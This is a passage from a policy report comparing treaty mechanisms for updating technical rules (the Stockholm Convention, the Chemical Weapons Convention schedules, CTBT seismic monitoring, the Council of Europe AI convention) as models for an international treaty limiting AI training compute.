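Several governments have used this opt-out to gain time. In May 2013 the conference listed HBCD, a flame retardant used in building insulation. Two days before the listing took effect in November 2014, the European Union refused it because of a temporary conflict with EU law, and promised to accept it by 21 August 2015. Two days before that deadline the EU extended its refusal, which it withdrew in April 2016. These dates come from the depositary's record, the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*. Japan took longer over PFOA, one of the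 "forever chemicals" (PFAS) that barely break down in nature. It refused the listing in November 2020 and accepted it in February 2025.

The convention also lets a state make an opt-in declaration when it joins. A new listing then binds that state only if it formally accepts the listing, and takes effect on the ninetieth day after it does. Eighteen parties have such declarations in force, including China, India, Russia, Canada, South Korea and Australia. Estonia, Slovakia and Spain withdrew theirs.

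The default matters a great deal. When the listing of UV-328, an additive in plastics, took effect in February 2025, only six of the 168 parties without declarations had refused it. By May 2026, none of the 18 parties with declarations had accepted it. The default may not explain the whole difference, because governments with slow procedures or strong objections are also more likely to make a declaration.

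### The resulting patchwork

The survey of environmental treaties reported that Australia had accepted none of 20 added substances, India 8 and China 11. The total counts one chemical twice because the parties listed it in two annexes by separate decisions. China has since accepted six more. The updated counts below come from the depositary's record, including the May 2026 copy in the United Nations' *Chapter XXVII*.

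| Party with an opt-in declaration | Accepted, according to the survey | Accepted by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| India | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Russia | Not reported | 10 of 20 |
| Canada | Not reported | 15 of 20 |
| China | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| South Korea | Not reported | 20 of 20 |

None of the six had accepted the three further chemicals that took effect for most parties in February 2025. China's latest acceptances, in March 2023, covered changes the conference had adopted in 2015 and 2017. Even South Korea, which has accepted all 20, took 15 to 45 months after each notice to accept. An AI treaty with an opt-in declaration could therefore leave the leading states under different compute limits for years, even if none objected to the new limit.

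The counts do not show exactly what each country permits, because a government can ban a chemical without accepting the treaty change. In July 2025 Australia banned the import, export and manufacture of three PFAS under its own chemicals standard, according to the NSW Environment Protection Authority's *Three PFAS Chemicals Banned This Week* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Australia Has Banned 3 'Forever Chemicals'* (2025) explains that the government had not completed the domestic work needed to ratify the amendments. The ban came 16 years after the conference restricted PFOS, the first of the three to be listed. A national ban gives other countries less assurance than a treaty commitment, because the government can repeal it without breaching the treaty.

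The Australian parliament's role accounts for part of the delay. The Department of Agriculture's *Stockholm Convention* states that parliament must ratify each chemical separately. Australian law uses dynamic reference, but only for changes that bind Australia. *Stockholm Convention*, by the industrial chemicals regulator AICIS, defines the treaty "as amended and in force for Australia from time to time". A law implementing an AI treaty could copy that wording.

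### An American court refuses to enforce a decision

The American exemption for methyl bromide gave rise to the leading case on whether decisions by a treaty's parties bind companies in the United States. The parties allowed 8,942 tonnes for 2005, authorising 7,659 tonnes of new production and expecting the rest to come from existing stocks. They also agreed that governments should take available stocks into account and that users should take all feasible steps to reduce their needs.

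EPA authorised the full 7,659 tonnes without first deducting the stocks, and let other users draw on the stocks too. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only so far as they were consistent with the protocol, and that the parties' decisions defined what was consistent.

In August 2006 the D.C. Circuit ruled against NRDC. The court noted that Congress had defined the protocol to include adjustments and amendments in force, and both sides agreed that these decisions were neither. It added that the protocol only committed the parties to decide later which uses were critical, which it called an "agreement to agree". It found that the decisions filled a gap in the treaty instead of interpreting its words. The court also noted that the other parties had not started the protocol's non-compliance procedure against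 the United States. It concluded that the parties had made a political commitment, which they could enforce through negotiation but not in an American court. EPA's rule was therefore lawful even if it was inconsistent with the parties' decisions.

Judge Randolph, who wrote the opinion, illustrated the point with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, Germany and France agreed to save fuel. If their representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, he argued, nobody would think they had changed American law.

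The court also warned that treating the decisions as law would raise serious constitutional questions, because Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The court avoided those questions by reading the statute narrowly. A law journal note on the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017), calls this passage dicta, meaning remarks that do not bind later courts. Judge Edwards agreed with the result but stressed in a separate opinion that the holding was "precise and limited". NRDC lost again in 2008, when it challenged the exemption for 2007, according to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2008).

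### Writing an AI law that avoids the result

If an AI treaty left a technical body to set a training limit later, an American company could argue that the limit was another agreement to agree. The proposal in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* would face a version of this problem, because it recommends that a new organisation specify, after the agreement begins, the conditions under which states may relax the limit. Without action by Congress, those conditions would probably have no force in American courts. If Congress had copied the original limit into a statute, companies would still have to obey that limit after the organisation relaxed it, but could ignore any lower limit the organisation set.

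The most secure solution is to put the numbers in the treaty that the United States approves and copy the whole schedule into the implementing law, so that no later body would be making law for American companies. The Montreal negotiators put their first CFC schedule in the treaty itself.

For changes outside the schedule, Congress could define the agreement to include later changes to its annex, as it did for Montreal adjustments. The court mentioned that definition without criticising it, but did not need to decide whether an adjustment could bind a company automatically. Its constitutional concerns might apply to such adjustments too. Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide in 1998, when it ordered EPA to follow the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October that year, so later adjustments would not change the duty.

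A safer method is for an American agency to make each change. Congress could require the agency to issue a rule within, say, 60 days of any new treaty limit, and set the range within which the agency could act. A company that exceeded the limit would then be breaking an American regulation issued under an American statute. If the agency missed the deadline, a court could order it to act, because the duty would come from Congress. The statute could also set a lower limit that applied automatically until the agency issued the rule.

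The methyl bromide law required EPA to make its schedule "not more stringent than" the protocol's, so the agency could not go beyond the international standard. An AI law should let the agency set stricter limits than the treaty's if a dangerous model appears between meetings. The court also allowed EPA to withhold the total size of the national methyl bromide stockpile while a dispute over confidentiality continued, although NRDC's case depended partly on that figure. AI companies would probably claim that their computing capacity is confidential too, so Congress would need to specify which totals the agency must publish.

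## The Chemical Weapons Convention: changing the list of controlled chemicals

The commentary on a draft AI treaty cites the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. The convention bans chemical weapons in general terms, and its list determines what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. A government that develops a new nerve agent as a weapon therefore breaks the convention even if the agent is not on the list. The ozone and toxic chemicals treaties, by contrast, control only the substances on their lists.

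### A ban by purpose and a list for inspectors

Article II defines every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", such as medicine, farming or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also fit the stated purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is lawful for treating water but is a chemical weapon in a bomb. A laboratory may hold a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not several hundred kilograms.

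The convention's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. Negotiators chose the chemicals by their toxicity, history of use in war and commercial usefulness, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's authority for the convention. Schedule 1 has the tightest controls and includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, as the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains. Governments send annual declarations about scheduled chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention. OPCW inspectors can also check some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals.

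An AI treaty could similarly pair a general ban on building superintelligence with an annex of compute thresholds above which developers must declare training runs. A company that found a more efficient training method might stay below every threshold, but it would still break the ban if it built a superintelligent system. The annex could also cover data centres that could train a large model, even if their owners use them for something else.

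However, purpose is a poor test for AI, because a developer could build a dangerous system while sincerely trying to cure diseases, whereas nobody stockpiles nerve agent by accident. The general ban would have to depend on what a system can do, which nobody can measure before training it, or on what its developer had reason to expect. Both tests are vaguer than a compute limit, and courts might hesitate to convict anyone on either. The convention's test of types and quantities would be easier to apply. If a company said it was training a weather model, inspectors could ask why it needed ten times the usual compute and a large collection of computer code.

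### The slow and fast procedures in Article XV

*Article XV* sets out two procedures for changing the convention's text. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the parties support considering the proposal. A majority of all parties must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against. It enters into force for every party, including any that abstained, 30 days after all those that voted for it have ratified it. With 193 parties, an amendment therefore needs at least 97 votes in favour and at least 97 ratifications.

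The fast procedure covers administrative and technical changes to the annexes. Every change to the Annex on Chemicals qualifies automatically, which prevents disputes over scope like the one about the shipping carbon price. The procedure cannot change the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand of another at short notice, or parts of the rules on confidentiality. Governments can therefore accept quick changes to the list without worrying that the same procedure will expose their military sites.

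Any party can propose a technical change. The OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council, which has 41 member governments, has 90 days to recommend that the parties adopt or reject it. The parties then have 90 days to object, and if none does, the recommendation stands. A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, where every party has a vote. The Conference tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. An approved change normally enters into force for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them.

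A state that objects can therefore force a debate and a vote, but it can't exempt itself from the change. The survey of environmental treaties would class this as a hard majority, the rarest of its four families. If nobody objects, the process takes about a year from the proposal, by which time a compute limit would be three to 16 times too high, depending on how fast training efficiency improved. The Montreal adjustments take about 14 months, and changes under SOLAS take at least two years.

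### The first change to the schedules

On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents reportedly developed by Soviet scientists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The general ban already covered the poison, but no schedule listed it. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces how states added it to the schedules. Kelle worked at the OPCW during most of these events.

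| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | The Salisbury poisoning |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia proposes five groups of its own |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the joint proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes to reject the Russian package |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second |
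| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the joint proposal and a shorter Russian one |
| 7 June 2020 | Both changes enter into force |

The process took 27 months from the poisoning and nearly 20 months from the first proposal. It produced the first change to the schedules since the convention entered into force 23 years earlier.

More than seven months passed before anyone made a formal proposal. In April 2018, Guatemala asked whether the incident might lead to a change in the list, and Russia suggested that the Director-General draft a proposal. But only a party to the convention can start the procedure. Kelle thinks the governments calling for a change did not fully understand this. An AI treaty could avoid this delay by letting its technical body, as well as the parties, propose changes.

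The joint proposal defined its two families of chemicals so broadly that they covered about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting ring-shaped variants, while Russia's versions of the same families covered only seven. Russia objected that some of the molecules in the joint proposal might not be very toxic. A narrow definition leaves harmless chemicals uncontrolled, but a weapons programme can evade it by slightly altering a molecule. Negotiators on AI would face a similar choice between limiting all large training runs and listing particular kinds of model.

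The Director-General found that one of Russia's five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Council rejected the whole package largely for that reason. Russia later dropped this group, and the Conference then adopted both proposals by consensus at the same time. Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect in mid-October 2019, about eight months sooner.

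### Whether the main powers had to agree

Two thirds of the parties could legally have adopted the joint proposal over Russia's opposition, but they made a deal with Russia instead. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia shifted its position after other states accepted Russia's alternative proposal. The Russian additions included chemicals from patents that the US Army obtained in the 1980s, so Russia could show that the change was not aimed only at weapons linked to Moscow.

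The possibility of a vote probably encouraged Russia to compromise, since it could have ended up bound by the joint proposal with nothing in return. But nobody can tell from one case whether the other parties would have outvoted Russia. The additions were also easy to accept because the general ban already prohibited these chemicals as weapons, and the OPCW's scientific advisers had found no commercial use for any of the suspected novichok families they reviewed. A lower compute limit in an AI treaty would take away computing power that American and Chinese companies want to use, so a deal would be much harder to reach and a vote would be more likely to drive one of the two countries out of the treaty.

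The new list was soon incomplete. In August 2020, about ten weeks after it took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was on no schedule but combined features of chemicals that the parties had just added. The general ban still covered it, but was hard to enforce. In October 2021, 45 states put formal questions to Russia, which, according to Kelle, replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. When Kelle wrote in 2022, no state had requested a challenge inspection. A general ban on superintelligence would also be hard to enforce if the suspect were a major power.

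### The scientists who advise the OPCW

Novichoks stayed off the schedules for so long partly because experts could not confirm what they were. When the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent specialists, considered them in 2011, it had only contradictory publications about their structures and no way to check them. After the Salisbury poisoning, the Director-General asked governments for information. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, and it sent papers and patents that it had already cited to suggest that Western states had made the agents.

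The technical body of an AI treaty would depend on governments and companies in the same way. If a developer found a method that cut the compute needed for training by 90% and kept it secret, the body would have no reason to recommend a lower limit. The treaty would need to require developers to report such discoveries, with strict rules on who could read the reports.

The Director-General can set up temporary working groups of the board to study particular subjects. The AI group ran throughout 2025, with 15 members from 14 countries, and published its findings in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It concluded that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It also warned that automated laboratories, which people can increasingly operate remotely, could change the signs by which inspectors recognise a weapons programme.

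The group made 16 recommendations. It wants the OPCW to draw up a list of warning signs that someone is misusing AI, and to build an AI system that processes governments' declarations, with human review. It also suggests using AI to search for new ways of making known weapons from chemicals that are not on any schedule. If AI makes such routes easier to find, the schedules will become outdated faster and the general ban will matter more.

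The group's recommendations do not bind states or change the schedules of controlled chemicals. The group was still politically useful, because the United States and the European Union paid for its work and China hosted one of its three meetings. But the Director-General decided to create it in July 2024, and its final report came 20 months later, in March 2026. The group concluded that no single assessment would be sufficient and recommended continued monitoring. An AI treaty would need permanent staff for this monitoring, because a compute limit could stop being useful before a temporary group finished its report.

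### How many parties have passed the laws

Article VII requires each party to extend the convention's prohibitions to people and companies, with criminal penalties that also apply to its citizens abroad. Each party must also set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and other governments. The figures below are as of 31 July 2025 and come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

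| Measure | Parties, out of 193 |
|---|---|
| Has a National Authority | 192 |
| Has reported an implementing law | 166 |
| Has a law covering all the basic measures | 130 |
| Has given effect to the 2019 schedule changes | 82 |

The basic measures are those that even a country without a significant chemical industry needs, such as definitions, penalties and controls on trade. In 2013, 107 parties had all of them, and the total has risen by 23 in the 12 years since. Somalia is the only party without a National Authority, which suggests that creating an office is much easier than passing a law.

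The last row is the most relevant to a treaty with changing limits. The new schedules have bound every party since June 2020, yet five years later 82 parties, fewer than half, had reported implementing them, including those where the changes applied automatically. Another 12 were still working on it. The remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW, so the true number may be somewhat higher than 82. In the group of Western European and other states, 21 of 29 had reported implementing the changes, compared with 13 of 52 in Africa.

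Part of the difference probably comes from how each law refers to the schedules. Some countries copy them into a statute, and others put them in regulations or a national control list. Kiribati uses dynamic reference, meaning that its act, reproduced by PacLII, a database of Pacific law, defines the convention to include any present or future change that binds Kiribati. Even a government that wants a change can be late in bringing it into force. Canada co-sponsored the joint proposal, but the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes came into force for Canada, eight months after the date that applied to all parties.

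An out-of-date schedule does less damage if the national law also contains the general ban, because prosecutors can still charge someone who makes an unlisted poison as a weapon. The main gap is then that declaration rules and trade controls don't cover the unlisted chemical. An AI law that contained only a compute threshold would have no general ban to fall back on.

Few countries have data centres large enough to train the leading models, so an AI treaty could work with far fewer than 193 national laws at first. Developers might then move to a country that had joined the treaty but passed no law. The parties could discourage this by allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries whose implementing laws were in force and up to date with the annex.

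## Technical working groups before a treaty: nuclear test monitoring and AI testing

The experts who advise on ozone and chemical weapons serve governments that have already joined a treaty, but the Group of Scientific Experts began work before its treaty existed. From 1976 it met in Geneva to design and test a seismic network that could detect underground nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty adopted much of that design in 1996. The treaty has still not entered into force. A network of government AI institutes has also begun joint technical work, but China was not among its founders.

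### A mandate limited to seismology

The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere left underground tests legal, partly because their seismic waves are hard to distinguish from those of earthquakes. In Geneva in 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War had considered a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts, but it was never built. They also could not agree how many suspicious events would need inspection each year. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the Soviet estimate was 20 and the American estimate was 100. After another meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve little and that experts needed a permanent group with a political mandate.

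The Geneva disarmament conference created the Ad Hoc Group on 22 July 1976 to specify a network of seismic stations, a way to exchange their data, and centres to process them. The conference limited the group to seismology "for political reasons", according to *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013). A confidential Canadian account, *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977), states that the group's mandate also excluded how governments would use the data to judge whether a state had cheated.

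Governments appointed the experts, and any member of the conference could send some. Soviet experts missed the first session but had joined the Americans by April 1977. China was only an observer at the time of the group's third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984) but took part fully by 1991. According to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, more than 50 countries participated over the two decades, and every report had to be agreed unanimously.

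Because the group needed unanimity, political demands could shape its technical decisions. In 1977 several delegates said that the system needed only one international data centre, but the Soviet Union insisted on having another on its own territory. The group gave way and recommended several centres "in order to achieve a reliability acceptable to all". The Soviet Union also proposed holding the main trial only after a treaty entered into force, but later dropped this condition. Had it not done so, the trial would still not have taken place, because the treaty is not yet in force.

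### What the three tests found

American, British and Soviet negotiators held separate three-way talks on a test ban from 1977 to 1980, without success. The experts kept working and ran three large trials of their monitoring system, mostly using earthquakes.

| Test | Participation | Data centres | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | 83% of station messages arrived, after resending |
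| April–June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | The same three and Canberra | All four centres reported only about 40% of events |
| January 1995–February 2000 | 60 countries, with 133 stations by August 1996 | One, near Washington | A single centre could do the work |

In 1984 the stations sent short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, over weather services' telex network. At first only 74 per cent of the messages reached the data centres, with rates of 96 per cent for Europe and 40 per cent for Peru. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), the largest cause of these failures was probably poor organisation, including wrong message headings and countries that announced their participation late. The two weeks set aside for preparation were also far too short.

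The 1991 test added recordings of the seismic waves themselves. For 42 days, four centres analysed the data and tried to reconcile their lists of events. The first results, published by the Conference on Disarmament (1991), show low agreement between the centres. The Conference also acknowledged that the group had not yet addressed how to tell an explosion from an earthquake. North and Stead report that reconciling the four lists was so complex that the experts came to prefer a single centre. The experts had settled that question on political grounds 14 years earlier, and the test gave them evidence on it. They still needed politics to change before they could act on everything they had learned. According to North and Stead, rapid political change after the test removed old objections to sending continuous data in real time.

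The third test ran daily from January 1995 and, in its first year, usually published a list of events within 48 hours. It recorded 99,212 events in five years. The group's own assessment, *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), found that one centre could handle the expected volume of data on time, but that the system needed better security and more backup equipment. Experiments also showed that the system could process data from other kinds of sensor.

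### From the trial network to the treaty's annex

Formal negotiations began in January 1994, and the Conference on Disarmament instructed its negotiating committee to take the experts' work into account. The experts met in late 1995 mainly to recommend the treaty's auxiliary seismic stations, which send data on request (Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer, 1995, *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network*). By August 1996, 32 of the treaty's 50 planned primary stations and 38 of its 120 auxiliary stations were already operating in the trial.

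Most of the 90 auxiliary stations in the trial were not on the final list. Too many were in North America, Europe and Australia, where stations were easiest to find, so the treaty's planners replaced many of them with sites elsewhere.

The first annex to the treaty's protocol lists 337 facilities:

| Type | Facilities | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 stations | Waves through the ground |
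| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound in the ocean |

The group had prepared only the seismic part, but Dahlman says its design served as a template for the other parts. Dahlman chaired the group from 1983 and Console was a member, so both have reason to think well of it. The number of trial stations in the annex and the transfer of the trial's software to the treaty's data centre in Vienna support their view. It is harder to judge whether the preparation shortened the negotiations, because the end of the Cold War also helped.

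The nuclear test ban treaty's procedure for technical changes closely follows the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Parties can use it to change the number of stations of a given type if the states directly affected agree. Adding a new type of monitoring requires a full amendment, which any party can block with a no vote. Dahlman warns that a system defined by treaty can become obsolete as science advances, and notes that seismologists have built many stations of equal quality outside the official network. An AI treaty would have this problem much sooner, so its procedure for technical changes should also cover new monitoring methods, at least where they reveal no more sensitive information than the old ones.

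### Forty-four states that must ratify

A separate annex to the test ban treaty lists 44 states with nuclear power or research reactors that took part in the 1996 negotiations, all of which must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, so when India objected to the text, the talks ended without agreement on 9 August 1996, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) recounts. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by majority vote. India could not block adoption there, but as one of the 44 states it could still prevent the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

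*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) reports that nine of the 44 states had not ratified at the end of 2008. Indonesia ratified in 2012, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which brought the number back to nine. The other eight are the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran.

The monitoring system already operates provisionally. A preparatory commission of the signatories runs it from Vienna and had 340 staff in July 2025, according to the CTBTO (2025), the treaty's organisation. The commission's budgets from 1997 to 2023 totalled about $2.89 billion, and almost 80 per cent went to verification (CTBTO, 2023). In 2006, when the system was about 60 per cent complete, 20 of its stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force.

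Good monitoring did not persuade every government to accept the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and opponents cited doubts about verification and about maintaining American weapons without tests. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons the year before. The seismologists could show how large an explosion in a given region had to be for their network to detect it, but governments still disagreed about how large an undetected explosion they could tolerate and whether they wanted to give up testing at all.

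An AI treaty with a similar list of every country with large data centres would give each of them a veto. Drafters could instead require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of other states. Either of those two could still keep the treaty from entering into force, but a limit on training would have little value without both. The signatories could also agree to begin exchanging reports before the treaty takes effect, as the test-ban signatories did with seismic data.

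### The network of AI institutes

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced AI models after a summit in Britain in November 2023, and other governments followed. A year later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. During 2025, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

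The network's joint exercises resemble the seismologists' early trials because their main purpose is to find out whether different testers get the same results. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose trained parameters anyone can download. They tested its general knowledge, its ability to answer from a supplied text without inventing facts, and its performance in several languages. Small differences in how the testers set up the model and the questions could change the scores.

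Singapore led a second exercise in 2025 to test whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Testers gave two models translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered subjects such as crime, privacy and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. People and another AI model both judged whether the answers were acceptable, and they sometimes disagreed. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. A treaty that relied on such tests would have to specify how answers are judged as well as which questions are asked.

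The third exercise, also in 2025, examined AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants focused more on problems with testing methods than on ranking the models, because an agent's result depends on the tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow it.

The institutes have learned to compare methods through these exercises, but the exercises concern how finished models behave. To limit training by treaty, governments would also need to agree on how to measure a training run and how to inspect a data centre. The network has no mandate to prepare a treaty, although one proposal would give national institutes treaty powers. The seismologists had such a mandate, and according to Dahlman, governments agreed to pay for stations and tests because of it.

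China's absence from the network's founding members is a larger weakness. Chinese research institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The network can test models in Mandarin without China, but it can't establish which records Chinese developers keep or what Chinese officials would let inspectors see. In Geneva, American and Soviet experts had to resolve such questions together, and sometimes did so badly, as with the data centres. Even if a method the network developed alone were technically sound, Chinese officials might see it as an American and European proposal.

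China could join the network, or the two countries could create a separate technical group through their new dialogue on AI. A group under the United Nations would include more countries, but the UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence and does not run trials. In any of these forums, the first tests could avoid exposing commercial and military secrets by using openly available models and training runs set up for testing. The Soviet Union took part in the 1984 seismic test on similar terms, when stations exchanged only summaries of their signals. They began exchanging continuous data a decade later.

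### What an AI group could settle first

An AI group could start with how to count training compute. One method uses the design of the model. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

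Inspectors who did not trust a developer's figures could instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the average share of peak speed achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 30 days at 40 per cent of that speed, would perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just above a limit of 10²⁵, but at 35 per cent the total would fall below it. The parties would need to agree on how to measure this share before a dispute arose, because afterwards each would favour the method that put its own companies under the limit.

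The group would also need to decide which computation to include in the total. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and have a model attempt many problems so that they can reward the successful attempts. The group would have to decide whether to count this work, whether to count failed runs, and how to count low-precision arithmetic. It could test its rules by giving the same records to teams in several countries, having each calculate the total separately, and revising the rules until the answers matched. The seismologists found in 1991 that such answers could differ widely between their four data centres.

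Reporting needs its own trial, in which developers could file reports on an invented training run through their governments. The group could then see which reports arrived late, incomplete or in the wrong form. The 1984 test found such faults only because the experts counted every message. The group could also have a separate team try to alter the records, since a developer that exceeded the limit would have a strong reason to falsify them.

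Trial inspections would be the most useful preparation and the hardest to arrange. The seismologists' mandate did not cover inspections, but Dahlman describes a closer precedent. Britain and Norway spent several years studying how to confirm that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Their work covered controlled access to sites and "information barriers", devices that show inspectors only the type of result agreed beforehand and hide the underlying measurements. In an AI version, a host could carry out several training runs of different sizes and ask foreign inspectors to identify those above a limit. A second team would try to work out what else the inspectors could have learned about the chips, the code or the model.

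The group would have to work much faster than the seismologists, whose first two large tests were more than six years apart. If efficiency kept tripling each year, a compute limit would become more than a thousand times too high in that time. Small trials every few months would suit AI better than one large test each decade. The group could publish a provisional counting rule after the first trial and correct it after each later one.

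## What governments have agreed on AI so far

None of the main international forums on AI has a mandate to limit training compute, or even to agree on how to measure it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has drawn up a binding AI treaty that is not yet in force. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks and open a channel for reporting incidents. The United Nations has a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI, and the G20 group of large economies has issued principles.

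| Forum | Could it create a technical rule? | Could it update one? | Could it enforce one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Only through an amendment or a new protocol | Only if every party accepts the amendment | No, each party supervises itself |
| US–China dialogue | Only if both governments widen its mandate | Whenever both agree | No |
| UN scientific panel | No, it assesses evidence | No | No |
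| UN Global Dialogue | No, it holds discussions | No | No |
| G20 | Only as a political commitment | By consensus | No |

### Duties under the Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It requires each party to ensure that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, parties must protect privacy and equality, and make sure somebody is accountable for harm. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions. Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government's existing laws may be enough to comply.

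Article 16 comes closest to regulating dangerous systems. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life. These measures must require testing, "where appropriate", before first use and after significant changes. Each party must also judge for itself whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban.

The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a government can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration, which it can change at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three of these declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, Ukraine will take other measures,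 and the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act. A draft EU decision published by EU Monitor made the AI Act and other EU law the only means of carrying out the convention in the EU. A treaty to limit AI training could not allow such a choice, because most of the companies it needs to restrain are private and don't act on behalf of public authorities.

The convention also leaves out much of what a limit on training would have to cover. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore probably train a model far more capable than any before, and the convention would not apply until the company released it. The parties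 have agreed to exchange information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

### A risk assessment method outside the treaty

The convention has no technical annex, and its articles contain no compute threshold, required test or scale for rating risks. Instead, the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which negotiated the convention, adopted a separate method for assessing risks and impacts, called HUDERIA, in November 2024. HUDERIA is guidance, and governments may use it, adapt it or choose another method.

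An assessor using HUDERIA first examines an AI system's purpose, design and setting to find out which rights the system might affect and whether it needs a fuller assessment. The assessor then consults the people the system could affect and rates each possible harm by how serious, widespread, reversible and likely it is. Finally, the assessor plans how to reduce the harms, and repeats the process as the system or its setting changes.

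The method would suit a city deciding whether to let software screen benefit claims. It would be much less useful for deciding whether a company may start a large training run, because the model has no particular use yet and the people it might harm could be anyone.

The Council of Europe can revise HUDERIA without waiting for parliaments to ratify the changes only because HUDERIA is not binding. A later agreement could make an AI testing method and its updates binding, as SOLAS does with its code for ships that carry offshore workers, but it would also have to give states a way to object.

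### The conference and the amendment clause

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and consider additions to it, but it can't adopt binding rules. It has no technical body, although it may suggest ways to bring in experts. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and must also set up an independent body at home to oversee compliance. Parties that disagree about what the convention requires must negotiate or choose another peaceful method, and neither can take the other to court under the convention.

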